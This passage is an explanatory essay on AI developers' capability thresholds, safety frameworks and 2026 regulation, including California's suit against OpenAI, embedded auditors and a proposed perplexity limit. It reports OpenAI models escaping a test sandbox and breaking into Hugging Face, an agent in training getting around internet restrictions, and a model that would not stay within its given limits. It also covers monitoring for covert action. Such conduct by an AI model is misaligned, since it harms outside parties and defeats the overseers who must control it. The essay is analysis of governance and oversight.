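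Under the 2025 revision, OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if another developer had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune also pointed out that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider high-risk models with suitable precautions. That change is smaller than it sounds, and less substantial than the allowance for rivals, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. Under the first version, OpenAI could have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

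OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks and said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of use. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the company's own list of changes incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it. A party that edits its own commitment can make the edits hard to notice, so outsiders have to compare the versions themselves.

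### The August slowdown

The Critical level had its first serious test on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed development because of its own AI's capabilities.

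A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said Astra was not involved. But the incident had made carelessness with the next model much more embarrassing, so it is hard to know whether the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI.

There is some evidence that the threshold mattered. OpenAI had tested Astra against a definition it had published more than a year before, and its response resembled the one it had promised for the Critical level. It also acted on preliminary results, before concluding that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had only wanted to calm the public after the break-in, it could have announced better security without saying that its next product might be dangerous.

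The evidence is weaker for the broader pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. For two weeks, the company stopped some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cited the Hugging Face incident, the early results for Astra and rapid progress in the company's research as reasons. These measures covered more than Astra, so the threshold alone does not explain them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping.

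OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. For the release, it relied on its own safeguards and not on the argument that a rival had released first.

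The safeguards had some commercial cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the strongest functions, and that its protections might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers would notice this, so the restraint was more than a statement of concern. But selling a model that could attack well-defended systems would have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and regulation, so some of the restrictions would have made sense even without a framework.

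Judging by the evidence from August, the Critical threshold probably delayed a valuable product by some weeks and made it safer to sell, but it did not keep the product off the market. OpenAI decided when the halt applied, what would end it and whether the company had met that standard. Its competitors were also dealing with security incidents that summer, which may have made a short delay less expensive.

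### Restraint without a threshold

The pause in September had a different cause. OpenAI disclosed that on the 20th an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, and it stopped the training run. It then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites. Either way, OpenAI was responding to what its models had done rather than to a new finding about their capabilities. It had already rated Astra Critical and released it.

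On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Giving up a planned launch was a larger sacrifice than the August delay. But customers would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions, and another incident could have been very damaging. OpenAI therefore had safety, publicity and commercial reasons to hold the model back, and these seem enough to explain this decision too, without a capability threshold.

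The Hugging Face break-in also suggests that the Critical threshold was in the wrong place to prevent that kind of harm. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, took no part, so every model involved had a lower rating or none. The 2025 framework required safeguards, before large-scale internal use, against the risk that a High model able to act independently for long periods might get past the company's own technical controls. Those safeguards failed, or OpenAI had not applied them well enough.

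In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. The timing invites suspicion, because the commitment had first become hard to keep that month, but the old rules did have a real gap. Limits on what models do might fill that gap better than another capability threshold. "No unauthorised access to outside systems" is a clearer line than "Critical", for the same reason that "no gas" was clearer than "some gas". Outsiders can also detect some violations of such limits. Hugging Face could report that somebody had broken into its systems, whereas the public had to rely largely on OpenAI to learn that Astra had reached Critical.

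## Capability thresholds backed by law, outside assessors or rivals

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets an enforcer outside the company hold developers to their safety frameworks. In *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Hirst and Hossain call it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

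SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains which thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it will reduce the risk. It must then follow that framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

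The developer still chooses the thresholds and may move them, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason. The law therefore does more to stop a company from quietly breaking a promise than from openly withdrawing it. A developer can also keep its stricter promises out of the document the state enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

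Within weeks of the new law taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity, allegedly without all the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Fortune, 2026). It read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act alone for long periods. Under SB 53 a court could decide which reading is right, which nobody could do for a purely voluntary policy. But OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and can revise it to fit its own reading.

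New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set maximum fines ten times higher. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state, not only the company, decide what was too dangerous. New York dropped that ban before the law was final.

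The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

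Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done and Meta has not. Signatories define their own risk tiers, but all of them must assess four dangers: biological, chemical and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't drop any of these just by editing its own policy. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but it still has to assess manipulation for European regulators.

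Few other governments have gone as far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that regulate advanced AI but have no leading developer of their own. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found.

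### Small fines and unreported incidents

The American fines are tiny beside the revenue of the largest developers. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005 per cent of that. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, which would be up to $600 million for OpenAI. If the company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before the safeguards were ready, even being sure of a $1 million fine would not deter it, but a $600 million fine would if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in twelve.

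A fine also requires somebody to learn of the violation. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". The July attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because the duty covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running when its models escaped. Reporting an incident to the state also does not make it public.

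Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European reporting rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. This allows something like salami tactics, even if nobody intends them, because a developer could lose control of its models dozens of times without any one escape being serious enough to report.

### California's suit against OpenAI

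Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court under law much older than SB 53. He claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which broadly means a danger or interference that affects the community at large, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", given the flawed environment OpenAI had chosen for its tests. The office also says that OpenAI had assured the public its experiments were strictly controlled, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times.

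*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Either remedy could matter far more than a $1 million fine. A court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order, and the company can't amend the order the way it amends a framework.

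OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI developers have recognised. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. By late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped containment, though other developers' models may have escaped too. If disclosure mainly attracts lawsuits, other companies will be tempted to disclose less.

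California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI has disclosed too little. He subpoenaed the company in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested the allegations.

If the deception claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for breaking a public safety promise even where no AI statute requires it to keep that promise. That would make named thresholds more binding, but it would also give developers a reason to make future promises vaguer.

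California's government has a lot to lose from a fight with the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that companies in the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued. He also had leverage over OpenAI that few enforcers have, because he could set conditions while the company needed his approval for its 2025 corporate restructuring. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

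### Assessors inside OpenAI

An attorney general usually acts after the harm is done. Assessors working inside a company could find out before a model's release that it had reached a threshold, and could say so if management disagreed. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this.

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four AI safety research groups. thezvi describes the terms. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment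 tests, and both sides hope to then do a broader assessment in early 2027. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says the assessors will see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. That is much more than a regulator under SB 53 would ordinarily see, but far less than an employee can. The assessors can't read Slack, where staff talk informally. They may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve management before speaking to anyone else. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves the individual assessors in many cases, and that it may withhold information from Apollo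 on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the deletions affect what readers can judge. A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a safety test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may still not learn what was left out.

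Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the agreements retreated from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access shortly before he left, and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. The three may have a grievance over their dismissal, but they also knew how the company dealt with outside investigators.

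OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. OpenAI also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays the NPR report. In its announcement, OpenAI called the arrangement a first phase and linked it to the White House AI accord it had signed in September, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

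The terms published so far do not provide employee-level access. They may improve, and OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in. For a capability threshold, though, what the projects examine matters more than access to Slack. thezvi points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI alone will still decide whether the next model has reached Critical and whether its safeguards are good enough.

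thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than to an auditor.

More access would not solve every problem. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Assessors may therefore need AI to check AI, and if so they will also need a way to check that AI's work.

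Anthropic's progress on its own pledge is harder to judge. METR's report on the company is public only in redacted form, so outsiders have seen information that Anthropic doesn't publish. That doesn't show that evaluators now work inside the company permanently or have the same access as employees. In the prospectus for its recent share sale, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines."

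### A limit that rivals could share

Both companies have argued that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit that none would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing the limit on perplexity, together with other measurements.

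Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5, making it roughly as uncertain as someone guessing among two and a half equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions.

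Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's internal code. When the company reached about 0.76, its models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. At that level, a model would typically assign the correct token a probability of about 50%.

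Perplexity has advantages as a common threshold. Developers already track it and can forecast it fairly well from the size of a planned training run, so they could anticipate reaching a limit. Tests of dangerous abilities take longer and become outdated as models improve. AI may soon speed up research on training, perhaps as early as 2027 in Pachocki's view. A falling perplexity score would show this acceleration whether people or machines had caused it.

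But the score reflects little of what happens to a model after this first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on this score set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2.

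Developers also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 240, but one divides it into 300 tokens and the other into 400. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second model seems far more capable. A company could therefore use fewer, longer tokens to make its model look less capable and stay within a limit. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would prevent this. The companies would still need a shared test set, and under a limit each would prefer one on which its own models did badly.

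### The number, the test and the penalty

Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. He expects surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not propose stopping there. Even with a precise number, developers would not know where serious danger begins, which is what Barrett and Dannenberg's groups needed to know before they would cooperate.

He also did not specify the test that would let developers go past the limit. His example of a suitable milestone was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. In OpenAI's 30 November post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on "monitorability", or how well people can oversee what a model is doing. They acknowledged that interpreting shared standards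 would "inevitably require some degree of judgment."

The 30 November post also proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safeguards and human abilities improved. Altman called this "a high-level idea" on X and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Neither proposal includes a penalty. The medieval guilds could shut a merchant out of valuable markets for breaking an embargo, but AI developers have no comparable power over one another. If one of them crossed the limit, the others could publicise it or cross the limit too. Their crossing would punish the first company only if the resulting race left it worse off than it had been under the agreement. A company whose new model sped up its own research might keep its lead permanently, so the threat would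 do little to deter it. Rivals would also have to know about the crossing, and each company measures its own unreleased models. Competition law could be another obstacle, since it generally restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

Microsoft gave the most concrete response, publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It could compare this score directly with OpenAI's because it had the same test data and split text in the same way. Suleyman said this was a special case. Employees of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures, and Ajeya Cotra urged other companies to publish theirs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Asianet Newsable reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety and doubted that people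 could control AI that improved itself without constraint. None of these responses commits a company to stop at a given score.

Anthropic has not published comparable figures. thezvi says that the company prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a specific alternative, and that securities law may make it risky to release such numbers before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported that Amodei called on 30 November for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

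### The White House accord and the Global Call

The companies reached one agreement in 2026, but it contains no capability limit. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and independent assessments of them. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, and it relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself.

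The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it let the four assessors in. It may also have given the company an easier standard to meet. On 12 September, Altman had promised employee-level access, but the accord asked only for independent assessments. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. A company can in this way replace its own promise with a weaker shared one without announcing that it has withdrawn the original.

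The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to set the enforceable limits on AI that companies have not. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and several employees of leading AI companies, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to back those red lines with robust enforcement. The appeal gave examples, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, but left governments to negotiate the list.

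In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues still treated agreement on which capabilities to prohibit as a matter for the future. In the jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what someone does with an AI system as what the system can do. A court can enforce a ban on conduct using evidence of what happened, but only after someone has broken it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.
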